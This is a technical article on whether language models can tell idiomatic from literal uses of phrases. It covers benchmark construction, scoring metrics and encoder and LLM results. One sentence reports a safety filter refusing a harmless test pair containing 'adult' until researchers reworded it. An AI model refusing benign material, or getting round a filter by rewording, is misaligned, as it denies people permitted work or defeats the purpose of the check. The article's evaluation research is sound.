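# Whether large language models can tell idiomatic from literal uses of the same phrase

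## Idiomatic and literal readings, and how a model's answers are scored

An idiom is a phrase with a conventional meaning that its separate words do not supply. To "break the ice" is to ease the stiffness among people who have just met, and a learner of English who knows both "break" and "ice" still has to learn this separately. Many idioms also keep their plain meaning, so the same words can go either way:

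- *Idiomatic:* Her story about the lost luggage broke the ice, and soon the whole table was talking.
- *Literal:* The tug broke the ice in the harbour so that the ferry could leave.

People hardly notice that they are choosing between the two. A program has to make the choice from the surrounding words, and a mistake carries over into whatever it does next. A translation system that takes the first sentence literally, for example, will produce a sentence about frozen water at the dinner table. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have worked on the problem for about two decades. In recent years they have usually taken a fairly small pretrained model and trained it further on sentences labelled by hand. They can also simply ask a large language model (LLM), such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, which reading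 is meant. How well LLMs do, and whether they beat the smaller specialised models, depends a good deal on the exact question and how the answers are scored.

### Phrases and their two readings

Most phrases are compositional, which means that their structure and the meanings of their constituents determine what the whole phrase means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). This is why people can understand sentences they have never met. Ciminari's *A Tough Row to Hoe*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, illustrates the limit of this principle with two examples from the psycholinguist Cacciari. Anyone who knows the words can work out "break a cup", but to understand "break the ice" in its social sense, they have to retrieve the whole phrase from memory. A phrase's literal reading is its compositional meaning, and its idiomatic reading, which some papers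 call "figurative", is the conventional meaning retrieved from memory.

Idioms are a type of multiword expression, a combination of words that behaves in some respect as one unit. Examples of multiword expressions include "by and large", phrasal verbs like "give up" and compounds like "dry run". The definition is not settled. *Multiword Expression Processing* (Constant, Eryiǧit and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field, uses a broad one, under which a phrase can qualify through its vocabulary, grammar, meaning or use, or just because its words occur together unusually often. Under this definition, "paper card" is an ordinary combination, but "credit card" qualifies because it is the established term, and "green card" qualifies because its meaning does not follow from its parts. *CoAM* (Ide, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition that excludes transparent combinations such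 as "stuck at", as well as proper names, which the survey includes. A model that marks "International Business Machines" as a multiword expression is therefore right under the survey's definition but wrong under *CoAM*'s.

"Idiom" is an awkward name for a phrase used literally, so *Casting a Wide Net* (Haagsma, Nissim and Bos, 2019) uses the term "potentially idiomatic expression", or PIE. *MAGPIE* (Haagsma, Bos and Nissim, 2020) defines a PIE as an expression that can have an idiomatic meaning, whether or not it has that meaning in a given context. "See the light" is a PIE both when a student finally sees the light after a second explanation and when a walker sees the light of the sun through the trees.

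Assuming that each phrase has two readings is a simplification. "Head hunter" has almost no literal use but several idiomatic ones, including a recruiter and a baseball pitcher who aims at the batter's head. For other phrases, the grammar can be enough to show which reading is meant. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) point out in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* that "he kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, while "the bucket was kicked by him" can hardly mean that. A model could learn to label such sentences from their form alone, without using the context.

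Idiomaticity also comes in degrees. *Sign of the Times* (Phelps, Pickard and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three noun compounds. "Insurance company" is transparent because it means a company that sells insurance. "Eager beaver" is partly opaque because the person is eager but is not a beaver. "Sugar daddy" is opaque because neither word points to the meaning. Researchers can measure these degrees by asking people to rate compounds. The English and Portuguese compounds in *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) had human ratings from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (literal) and were drawn about equally from each part of the scale.

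This scale describes the phrase, not the reading a particular sentence calls for, though the two are easy to confuse. "Sugar daddy" is at the opaque end in any sentence, while "break the ice" has an opaque meaning and a transparent one, and which applies depends on the sentence. A phrase like "insurance company" has no idiomatic sense, so a model can label it correctly every time without looking at the rest of the sentence. Only phrases that actually occur in both readings test whether a model uses context.

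### Four tasks that pass for understanding

Papers on idioms often speak of "understanding" or "processing" them, and the words cover at least four different tasks.

The most common task is *idiomaticity detection*, in which the model labels a marked phrase in a sentence as idiomatic or literal. Some uses don't clearly fit either label, so datasets need rules for them. *AStitchInLanguageModels* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes sentences in which search data is a "gold mine" for marketers, sentences about an accident at an actual gold mine, and a review of a restaurant called Gold Mine. Its two-way task groups the restaurant name with the literal cases. Literal uses inside a larger metaphor, such as a plea to let the word of God be "our life vest", count as idiomatic. The "literal" class in such a benchmark therefore means "everything that is not idiomatic", and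 some errors on it will be disagreements about how to label names and extended metaphors.

In *idiom identification*, the model has to find the expressions in unmarked running text and mark which words belong to each. One sentence in the corpus of Ide and colleagues describes someone who grew up in the middle of nowhere on a dirt road, and the correct answer consists of two expressions, "grew up" and "the middle of nowhere". The words of an expression need not be adjacent, as with "pick up" in "pick me up at the station". Ide and colleagues call this task more realistic and more challenging than detection. An identification model can overlook an expression altogether, whereas a detection model is given the candidate phrase and its location.

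A third task is to *choose or state the meaning*. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues posed it as yes-or-no questions in which the model sees a sentence and one candidate paraphrase, and decides whether the paraphrase fits. For "night owl", the candidates include "nocturnal person" and "night hooter"; for "cutting edge", they include "most advanced" and "slicing edge". The wrong options stay close to the wording of the phrase to catch a model that relies on the meanings of the individual words.

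A correct label does not prove that a model has learned what the idiom means. Someone who has never heard "eager beaver" can still tell that a sentence about office overtime is not about an animal. One team in the 2022 competition applied this idea by encoding the phrase and its context separately and predicting the reading from how similar the two were. This method does not require the idiom's meaning at any step, and the system came third of twenty on phrases absent from the training data.

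The last task is to *represent the meaning in a vector*. Language models turn text into embeddings, long lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should receive vectors that lie close together. "Big fish" should land near "important person" in a sentence about a company and near "large fish" in a sentence about a lake. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues test this by swapping paraphrases into a sentence. Let $E$ be a sentence in which someone fears that a drug trial "would make me a guinea pig". Let $E_c$ be the same sentence with the correct paraphrase, "test subject", and $E_i$ the sentence with an incorrect one, "pig". The similarity scores ought to satisfy two conditions:

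$$sim(E, E_c) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad sim(E, E_i) = sim(E_c, E_i)$$

The idiom and its correct paraphrase should count as identical in meaning and be equally far from the sentence about a pig. *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Phelps, 2022) illustrates the same requirement with "swan song" and "final performance". Sentences with one or the other should be exactly similar to each other and equally similar to any third sentence. A model could meet this requirement by giving every pair of sentences a similarity of 1, so the organisers mixed in ordinary sentence pairs with known similarity ratings. They scored the result by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the model's ranking of the pairs matches the expected ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

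### How a model produces a label

An encoder model, such as BERT or its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector that takes account of the words on both sides. For a classification task, researchers add a small layer that turns the vector for the whole input into two scores, one for "idiomatic" and one for "literal". The label with the higher score is the model's answer, so a classifier of this kind always returns one of the two labels. The layer's weights start out random, so its scores are meaningless until the model is fine-tuned. During fine-tuning, the model processes batches of labelled sentences, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the correct labels score a little higher. The input also has to show which phrase is being classified. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues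 gave the model the sentence, then a separator marker, then the phrase on its own. On English phrases absent from the training data, this input format raised BERT's macro-F1 (defined below) from 0.69 to 0.82.

An LLM produces text, which researchers must convert into a label. In zero-shot or few-shot prompting, the researcher writes the task as an instruction without changing the model's weights, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Phelps and colleagues gave the GPT models an expression and a sentence containing it, asked whether the use was idiomatic or literal, and told them to return only the letter "i" or "l". Without that last instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo gave some other kind of answer for 28 of 916 English sentences, about 3%, and the researchers had to treat those answers as invalid. Ciminari and Barrón-Cedeño used a looser conversion in *A Tough Hoe to Row*. They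 asked a small Llama model to name any idiom in a sentence, then searched its answer for words such as "none" and "not". The label was literal if one of these words appeared and idiomatic otherwise, so even a rambling answer that never addressed the question could be labelled idiomatic.

Scores also depend on how the question is worded. Mi and colleagues asked the models each question in three equivalent phrasings and reported the average and the spread. Phelps and colleagues found that scores for GPT-3.5-turbo could differ by up to 0.04 between runs of the same prompting strategy, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two prompts is not worth much attention.

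Studies usually compare a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted LLM, but researchers can fine-tune LLMs too, as both Ide and colleagues and Ciminari and Barrón-Cedeño did. When an LLM does well, it is worth checking whether it had labelled examples to learn from.

### Two senses of "zero-shot"

This check is harder than it should be, because the literature uses "zero-shot" for two different things.

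In work on LLMs, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains an instruction but no worked example. Mi and colleagues use the term this way, and their "one-shot" condition puts one solved example before the question. In *SemEval-2022 Task 2*, "zero shot" means that a system trains on labelled sentences, none of which contains a phrase from the test. The data for that setting held 4,491 labelled sentences covering 236 expressions, so a fine-tuned encoder was trained extensively on the task but not on the test phrases. The competition's "one shot" setting added, where available, one idiomatic and one literal sentence for each test phrase.

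Phelps and colleagues use "zero-shot" in both senses when they compare prompted LLMs with fine-tuned encoders on the SemEval data. The encoders had been trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompts contained none. The comparison fairly tests which tool labels new phrases better, but it is a poor way to judge which model had learned more about idioms before any training for the task. Even when a phrase is "unseen" in the labelled data, a model may have been exposed to it in pretraining, because common idioms are bound to appear in the enormous amounts of unlabelled text used to pretrain both kinds of model. It is clearer to use *zero-shot prompting* for a prompt without worked examples and *unseen-expression setting* for a test on phrases absent from the labelled training data.

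### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of sentences with the correct label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Accuracy misleads when one reading is much more common than the other, and in idiom data this is normal (in MAGPIE, the largest English corpus, 70% of the instances are idiomatic and 28% literal). The remedy is to score each class separately. Take the idiomatic class. True positives (TP) are idiomatic sentences that the model labels idiomatic, false positives (FP) are literal sentences that it labels idiomatic, and false negatives (FN) are idiomatic sentences that it labels literal. Then:

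$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision tells how far one can trust the label "idiomatic" when the model gives it. Recall tells how many of the idiomatic sentences the model caught. A model can easily buy one at the expense of the other, so researchers combine them in the F1 score, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

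The same calculation, with the roles swapped, gives an F1 score for the literal class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{idiomatic}} + F_1^{\text{literal}}}{2}$$

Each class counts for half, however rare it is. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues chose macro-F1 for the detection task for this reason.

Suppose that 70 of 100 test sentences are idiomatic and a model answers "idiomatic" every time. Its accuracy is 70%. For the idiomatic class, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.7, which gives an F1 of 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. Both the accuracy and this F1 look respectable, but the model never labels a sentence literal, so its F1 for the literal class is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.41. The table compares this model with two others on the same 100 sentences. One is a coin toss, shown with its expected results, and the other gets 63 of the 70 idiomatic sentences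 right but only 18 of the 30 literal ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, idiomatic | F1, literal | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "idiomatic" | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 63 of 70 and 18 of 30 correct | 81% | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The model that ignores the sentence has much higher accuracy than the coin flip but a lower macro-F1. A macro-F1 in the 0.40s on a two-way task is therefore no sign of partial skill, since guessing can produce it. The model in the last row has an idiomatic bias, a tendency to choose the idiomatic reading regardless of context. It misses 40% of the literal sentences, which is hard to see from its 81% accuracy.

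Precision, recall and F1 are calculated differently for idiom identification than for detection. In identification, a true positive is an expression that the model has found, and the ordinary words it correctly left unmarked do not enter into the calculation. Scores also depend on how closely a marked expression must match the reference. Ide and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators by exact match, under which marking "middle of nowhere" instead of "the middle of nowhere" would count as both a missed expression and a false positive. Ciminari and Barrón-Cedeño give partial credit for overlapping characters when they score a model. An F1 of 0.6 can therefore mean quite different things in two papers on identification, and neither is comparable with a macro-F1 for detection.

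Macro-F1 can also be misleading because it pools the sentences of all phrases. If most phrases in a test appear mainly in one reading, a model can score well by giving each phrase its usual reading regardless of context. Mi and colleagues therefore also report strict consistency, the share of phrases for which a model labels every idiomatic and literal test sentence correctly.

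## MAGPIE and SemEval-2022 Task 2: the standard benchmarks and the encoders trained on them

How well a model can score by always giving each phrase its usual reading depends on how people collected the test sentences. For MAGPIE, researchers searched a large body of text for idioms and kept whatever mix of readings they found, whereas for SemEval-2022 Task 2, people looked for examples of each meaning. Encoder-based systems set the reference scores on both benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, before the current LLMs existed. Later comparisons with LLMs use those scores as the standard to beat, although some of the scores do not measure what the comparisons assume.

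### Building MAGPIE

Before MAGPIE, the largest English collections of labelled idioms each held fewer than 5,000 instances and fewer than 100 idioms. Haagsma and colleagues wanted a collection about ten times as large, which was too large for them to pick the sentences by hand.

They started from three dictionaries: Wiktionary, the *Oxford Dictionary of English Idioms* and the idiom list on UsingEnglish.com. Only 591 expressions appear in all three, so they accepted any expression in the Oxford dictionary that at least one of the other two also listed, which gave 2,007. They then removed 40, including "to go" and "have a go", because such phrases match a lot of irrelevant text. This eliminated more than 80,000 candidate sentences.

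Most of the sentences came from the British National Corpus, a collection of written and spoken British English. A search for the exact words "spill the beans" would miss "spill all the beans" and "the beans were spilled", so the extraction program developed by Haagsma, Nissim and Bos (2019) combined two methods. One parsed each sentence and searched for the idiom's words in the right grammatical relations, and the other searched for inflected forms of those words side by side. Together they found candidates with an F1 of almost 91% and returned just over 200,000. The researchers kept at most 200 per idiom, so that a few common idioms would not dominate the dataset, and added some sentences from a smaller corpus, which left 75,273 candidates.

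Crowdworkers then labelled the candidates. Each worker saw a highlighted phrase in its context, could hover over it for a dictionary definition, and chose "idiomatic", "literal" or "other". At first the task was open to anyone in six mainly English-speaking countries who passed a short test. Quality later fell sharply with an influx of workers who got every control question right while labelling at implausible speed. Some used each label exactly a third of the time. After several countermeasures failed, the researchers restricted the work to 54 people whose earlier answers they had checked themselves. Most sentences received three judgements, and difficult ones received more. The money ran out after about three quarters of the candidates had been labelled.

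The finished corpus has 56,622 instances of 1,756 idioms. About 71% are idiomatic and 29% literal, with less than 1% "other" or unclear. The annotators were unanimous on 79% of the instances.

The imbalance is much stronger within individual idioms than in the overall proportions. In MAGPIE, 1,035 idioms occur only in their idiomatic reading and 17 only in their literal one. The remaining 704 occur in both, but one reading is usually clearly more common. Only 81 idioms, fewer than one in twenty, are idiomatic between 40% and 60% of the time. One of these is "cold feet", whose 28 instances are evenly split. The type of text is also a clue to the reading, as phrases are idiomatic 87% of the time in parliamentary transcripts but 36% of the time in academic writing on the natural sciences.

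Haagsma and colleagues defend the imbalance on the grounds that earlier corpora deliberately favoured balanced idioms, and that a corpus has to include many skewed ones to represent how people use idioms. That is a good argument if the aim is to predict how often a translation system will go wrong on ordinary text, but the imbalance makes MAGPIE a weaker test of whether a model uses context.

### Two ways to divide the corpus

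The download page for the *magpie corpus* has two ready-made splits into training, development and test data. Both leave out the "other" cases and any sentence whose label has a confidence score below 75%. The first split assigns sentences at random, so most idioms in the test data also appear in the training data. The second keeps all the sentences for each idiom together, so no test idiom appears in the training data.

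Suppose the training data contain twenty sentences with "bear fruit", all idiomatic. With the random split, a model can learn to label every test sentence containing "bear fruit" as idiomatic. That doesn't help with the split by expression, because the test phrases don't appear in the training data. The model has to use either cues that carry over to new phrases, such as words that don't fit the rest of the sentence, or what it learned about the test phrases in pretraining.

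Zeng and Bhat (2021), in *Idiomatic Expression Identification using Semantic Compatibility*, trained and tested several models on both splits. They filtered the data more strictly, keeping only unanimously labelled sentences of up to 50 words. The test set for the random split has 4,030 sentences, and the one for the split by expression has 4,050. The second covers only 168 idioms, so a few frequent ones could noticeably change the score.

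### Zeng and Bhat's test of fit

Zeng and Bhat built their own model, DISC, on the idea that a phrase's literal meaning fits the surrounding words only when the phrase is used literally. "Behind her back" is idiomatic in "Tom said many bad things about Jane behind her back", where nothing else concerns the position of objects. In "He took one from an armchair and put it behind her back", the phrase is literal and gives the location that the verb "put" requires.

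DISC's task is harder than ordinary idiomaticity detection because the input is a sentence with no phrase marked. The model has to return the idiom if there is one, or nothing if the phrase is literal. It works in three stages.

DISC first gives each word two vectors. One comes from BERT and depends on the sentence, so "back" gets a different vector in each of the two examples. The other represents the word's ordinary meaning and comes from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. DISC also adds information about spelling, which helps with inflected forms, and about parts of speech, since many idioms share patterns such as verb plus noun.

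The second stage compares these vectors in what Zeng and Bhat call an attention flow layer. Let $a_i$ be the vector of word $i$ in one sequence and $b_j$ the vector of word $j$ in the other. The layer scores every pair:

$$h_{ij} = w^\top [\,a_i;\; b_j;\; a_i \circ b_j\,]$$

The semicolons join vectors end to end, $\circ$ multiplies them element by element, and training sets the weights $w$. For each word $i$, the layer turns its scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the other sequence:

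$$\tilde{b}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, b_j$$

It also does a similar calculation in the opposite direction and passes the results on with the original vectors. DISC has two such layers. The first combines the GloVe vectors with the parts of speech to represent the words' literal meanings more fully. The second combines that representation with the BERT vectors, which can reveal a mismatch between the literal meaning and the meaning in context.

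In the last stage, a small recurrent network takes the combined vectors and labels each word "idiomatic" or "literal". The words labeled "idiomatic" form the answer. DISC is trained only on these word labels, with no explicit signal for good or bad fit, so the claim that it checks for fit rests on its design and its results with new idioms.

Zeng and Bhat report two scores. The F1 score measures only whether the model detects that a sentence contains an idiom, with "idiomatic" as the positive class. Sequence accuracy is the share of sentences in which the model labels every word correctly. The table also includes a lookup method that labels every phrase idiomatic. On the random split, this method is given the exact start and end of each idiom.

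| Model | Random split: F1 | Random split: sequence accuracy | By expression: F1 | By expression: sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, always "idiomatic" | 0.867 | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0 |
| BERT with a simple classifier | 0.872 | 0.371 | 0.863 | 0.397 |
| RNN-MHCA, a metaphor detector | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.614 |
| DISC | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.705 |

DISC and the adapted metaphor detector perform about equally on familiar idioms. DISC is clearly better at finding the exact words of new idioms, which is the best evidence for the test of fit. But its F1 on new idioms is only 0.05 higher than that of a method that doesn't use the context.

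Zeng and Bhat argue that DISC does more than memorise, partly because its accuracy on an idiom was only weakly correlated (0.19) with the number of training sentences for that idiom. This is not very convincing, because memorisation could also produce a weak correlation. If an idiom is always used idiomatically, a model can learn its label from a handful of sentences, and more sentences add nothing.

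DISC did much worse on a smaller, better balanced dataset from SemEval 2013. With no idioms shared between training and test, its F1 was 0.588, below the 0.739 it would have scored by always answering "idiomatic". Zeng and Bhat attribute this partly to the training data, which covered only 31 idioms.

Some of the errors counted against DISC on MAGPIE are correct answers, because MAGPIE labels only one expression per sentence. Zeng and Bhat sorted 300 errors from MAGPIE's split by expression into types. In 42%, DISC missed the idiom altogether, as in "We have friends in high places", and in 29% it found only part of it, such as "of day" for "see the light of day". In another 10%, it returned a different idiom from the one MAGPIE had labelled in the sentence, such as "make a killing". DISC marked a literal phrase as an idiom in only 8%.

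### What 0.955 and 0.872 measure

Phelps and colleagues tested LLMs on MAGPIE and compared them with two scores from Zeng and Bhat, a best result of 0.955 and a baseline of 0.872. They present both scores as macro-F1, the measure they used for the LLMs, but both are F1 for the idiomatic class alone, and the difference between the two measures is large.

In the random test set, 76.5% of the sentences are idiomatic, so the lookup method gets an F1 of 0.867 by answering "idiomatic" every time. The baseline of 0.872 is hardly better than what a method can score without reading the sentence. The same constant answer would get a macro-F1 of 0.43.

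Zeng and Bhat's numbers limit the macro-F1 of the best model to between 0.89 and 0.92. The test set has about 3,082 idiomatic and 948 literal sentences, so an idiomatic F1 of 0.955 allows anything from about 290 false positives with no false negatives to about 265 false negatives with no false positives. The literal F1 is 0.82 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, and averaging each with 0.955 gives the range. The same reasoning puts the macro-F1 of the baseline between 0.48 and 0.80, and that of DISC on new idioms between 0.69 and 0.84. GPT-4, which scored 0.896 in the comparison by Phelps and colleagues, looks well behind the best model's idiomatic F1 but roughly level with its macro-F1.

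Even this comparison is loose. Phelps and colleagues used the 4,840 test sentences of the published random split, while Zeng and Bhat's stricter filter left 4,030, which were presumably easier because all the annotators had agreed on them. The 0.955 is also the score of RNN-MHCA, not DISC, and comes from the random split, where most of the test idioms also appeared in the training data. Zeng and Bhat took each model's score from the training checkpoint that did best on the test set, which makes all their figures somewhat optimistic. But the figures may be lower than a fully fine-tuned encoder would reach, because they kept BERT's own weights fixed and trained only the layers on top.

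### From AStitchInLanguageModels to SemEval-2022 Task 2

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same task. Its 2022 task on idioms grew out of the dataset *AStitchInLanguageModels*, for which Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues had twelve people search the web for sentences containing given noun compounds, such as "gold mine" or "night owl". They were asked to find seven to ten examples of each meaning of a compound where possible, and to include the sentences before and after. The dataset has 4,558 English examples of 223 compounds and 1,872 Portuguese examples of 113. Because the searchers looked for every meaning, rare meanings are more common in the dataset than in ordinary text.

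Their first experiments showed how much a few examples of a compound help. XLNet, an encoder of about BERT's size, reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on English compounds it had not met in training. With one to four training examples of each meaning, it reached 0.97. The higher score depended on giving the model the compound separately after the sentence. Without this, it scored 0.85 with the same examples. The separate copy probably helps the model connect a test sentence with what it has learned about that compound.

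For the competition, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues added Galician, a language closely related to Portuguese, and collected a new test set with 50 compounds in each language. It has 916 sentences in English and 713 in each of the others. The test labels stayed private, and teams had to upload their answers to get a score. This is an advantage over MAGPIE, whose labels are publicly available and may therefore have ended up in an LLM's training data.

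### Pub names and white meat

Subtask A keeps the labelling rules of *AStitchInLanguageModels*, which count names as literal and literal words inside a larger metaphor as idiomatic. A sentence about watching football at a pub called The Smoking Gun is therefore labelled literal, even though the phrase doesn't describe a gun.

Ordinary uses of fully compositional compounds such as "insurance company" also count as "literal". The English and Portuguese compounds span the whole range from opaque to transparent, so such cases are not rare. A reader might well dispute the labels of some compounds in the middle of that range. The Portuguese *carne branca*, "white meat", counts as idiomatic in a sentence about rising demand for white meat but as literal in a description of sole as a white, lean fish.

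A fine-tuned encoder can learn these conventions from thousands of labelled examples, which an LLM given a short prompt does not have. Phelps and colleagues asked their models whether the expression was "used idiomatically or literally" without mentioning names or extended metaphors. Some of the LLM answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable answers to that question.

At least two competing teams exploited the rule about names. The team that came third on unseen compounds ran a name-recognition program before its main classifier and reported "great improvements". Another team, which used no labelled training data, classified every compound with a capital letter as literal. For the rest it used word2vec, a 2013 method that, like GloVe, gives each word a fixed vector. It predicted which words would fit in the compound's place and checked whether the compound's own words resembled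 them. The system scored 0.761 on English, better than the organisers' fine-tuned multilingual BERT at 0.707.

### Scores on seen and unseen compounds

The table gives macro-F1 for some of the systems, all from 2022. "Unseen" is the competition's "zero-shot" setting, whose training data contain no Galician. "Seen" is its "one-shot" setting, which adds a few training sentences that contain the test compounds.

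| Setting | System | English | Portuguese | Galician | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | clay | 0.902 | 0.828 | 0.928 | 0.890 |
| Unseen | yxb | 0.895 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.850 |
| Unseen | HIT | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.687 | 0.772 |
| Unseen | Baseline (multilingual BERT) | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.507 | 0.654 |
| Seen | HIT | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Seen | clay | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.931 | 0.902 |
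| Seen | Baseline (multilingual BERT) | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.816 | 0.865 |

The 0.890 came from a team called clay, though Phelps and colleagues credit it to HIT, which scored 0.772 in that setting. Clay left a short description of its method but no paper. It continued pretraining its model on related text, enlarged the training data by translating sentences into another language and back, and then retrained on the predictions of an earlier version. Its Galician result is hard to explain, because clay had no Galician training data but scored higher in Galician than in English and beat the next team's Galician score by almost 0.18. The runner-up, yxb, scored 0.850 overall with a more ordinary spread across the languages, so its result may be the safer guide to how well encoders of that time could handle new compounds.

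Chu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *HIT at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, fine-tuned the large version of XLM-RoBERTa with a standard classification layer on top. They put separator markers around the compound unless it was capitalised and so probably a name. For the seen-expression setting, they started from their best model for unseen compounds.

The organisers concluded that the two settings call for different abilities, because few methods did well in both. One team came second on seen compounds but fell below the baseline on unseen ones. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues compare this to the difference between recognising a familiar idiom and noticing that an unfamiliar phrase sounds like one.

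The 0.939 is a sound result for the task as set, but part of it probably reflects knowledge of which compounds have only one reading. The organisers supplied 349 extra sentences for 250 compounds (some of these belong to the development data), with at most one sentence per label for each compound. About 150 of the compounds therefore came with a single label, presumably because the data held no example of the other. This was true of 37 of the 50 Galician compounds, which had 63 sentences between them. A system could give such a compound the same label throughout, and HIT did something similar, adjusting its predictions "based on the distribution of the labels" in the extra sentences. The baseline's Galician score rose from 0.507 to 0.816 with those 63 sentences, and it seems unlikely that it learned to read Galician contexts from so few.

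### Later encoders

Larger encoders mostly did better in 2022. HIT reported a clear gain from the large version of XLM-RoBERTa over the base version, and *HiJoNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022) compared multilingual encoders and reached the same general conclusion. Taking the vectors from a higher layer of the same model did not reliably help.

Hasan (2025) found that larger models did not consistently do better, in *Cross-Lingual Multiword Expression Identification and Idiomaticity Prediction*, a master's thesis at the University of New Brunswick. He fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-base on the data for the unseen-expression setting and compared them with earlier results for smaller encoders. Trained on English and Portuguese together, XLM-RoBERTa-large scored 0.648 on the whole test set, about the same as the organisers' baseline from three years earlier. mT5-base scored 0.394, barely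 above the 0.389 that giving every sentence the same label would have scored.

These results reflect training more than model size. The runner-up in 2022 also used mT5-base and scored 0.850. That team had enlarged its training data, used a loss function suited to unbalanced labels and combined several models, whereas Hasan used one standard configuration and left tuning to future work. He also appears to have given his models the sentences without specifying the compound, an omission that lowered BERT's score by 0.13 on new English compounds in *AStitchInLanguageModels*. His GPT-4o prompt likewise asked whether the sentence contained an idiomatic expression without specifying the phrase. GPT-4o scored 0.743 after fine-tuning, his best result but well below the leading encoders of 2022.

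### Subtask B: does similarity follow the meaning?

A system can win subtask A without representing what any idiom means. Subtask B is meant to test whether a system represents that meaning, by replacing "guinea pig" in a sentence with phrases such as "test subject" and "pig" and comparing the similarity scores.

The target score for an idiom and its correct paraphrase is always 1. For an idiom and a wrong paraphrase, the target is the score the model itself gives when comparing the correct paraphrase with the wrong one, so these pairs test whether the model is consistent. The final score is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. A model that gives every correct paraphrase 0.9 instead of 1 therefore loses nothing, provided these pairs still rank above the others.

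Teams could enter with or without training on similarity data that contained idioms. For the setting without such training, the organisers' baseline replaces each compound with a single new token whose vector is random, so that the model cannot build its meaning from "guinea" and "pig". Although the new token carries no meaning, this step alone raised the correlation on idiom pairs from 0.22 to 0.40 in the earlier English experiments, so part of the problem is that the literal words shift the sentence vector in the wrong direction. Phelps won this setting by replacing the random vectors with ones built by a method called BERTRAM, which uses the form of the phrase and a few sentences that contain it.

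| Setting | System | Idiom pairs | Ordinary pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idiom training | Phelps | 0.403 | 0.864 | 0.640 |
| No idiom training | Baseline | 0.226 | 0.831 | 0.481 |
| With idiom training | YNU-HPCC | 0.428 | 0.664 | 0.665 |
| With idiom training | Baseline | 0.399 | 0.596 | 0.595 |

Ordinary sentence pairs account for much of the overall scores of about 0.65. No team in either setting scored above 0.43 on the idioms. YNU-HPCC won the setting with idiom training but came nineteenth of twenty in labelling unseen compounds.

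## Prompted large models against fine-tuned small ones

Phelps and colleagues compared LLMs with the encoder scores of 2021 and 2022. In May 2024 they published results for thirteen models on SemEval-2022 Task 2, MAGPIE and a third dataset, FLUTE, and concluded that LLMs do not match models fine-tuned for the task, even at the scale of GPT-4. Those LLMs are now several generations old, but Ciminari and Barrón-Cedeño still cited the study in 2025 as evidence that LLMs tend to perform worse than other kinds of model, though its results support a narrower conclusion.

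### Thirteen models and two kinds of question

Four of the models were commercial: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The other nine could run on a good home computer. They were two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, a variant of Mistral-7B, Microsoft's small Phi-2, and five sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Not all of these models were large, since the smallest Flan-T5 has fewer parameters than BERT.

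For SemEval and MAGPIE, the one-letter prompt contained no definition of "idiomatic", no examples and none of the datasets' labelling rules.

In FLUTE, the model instead reads two sentences, one figurative and one literal, and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. For example, "Your brother is a big baby" contradicts a sentence calling him mature and adult. Google's safety filter blocked this pair until the researchers changed "adult" to "grown-up", and they counted such refusals as errors. GPT-3 drafted the sentences, crowdworkers edited them and experts reviewed the result. The idiom portion has 250 test pairs covering 69 idioms, none of which occurs in the training data.

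One sentence in each FLUTE pair is figurative by design, so a model that always assumes the idiomatic reading is not penalized. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can work with an idiom's meaning, not whether it can tell idiomatic from literal uses. Phelps and colleagues add that a model might sometimes infer the answer from the other words without knowing the idiom.

| Model | SemEval | FLUTE | MAGPIE |
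|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.636 | 0.936 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.668 | 0.936 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.672 | 0.924 | 0.721 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.645 | 0.820 | 0.559 |
| Mistral-7B variant | 0.539 | 0.812 | 0.587 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.505 | 0.602 | 0.483 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.479 | 0.373 | 0.314 |
| Phi-2 | 0.447 | 0.458 | 0.531 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B) | 0.514 | 0.940 | 0.753 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.452 | 0.956 | 0.456 |
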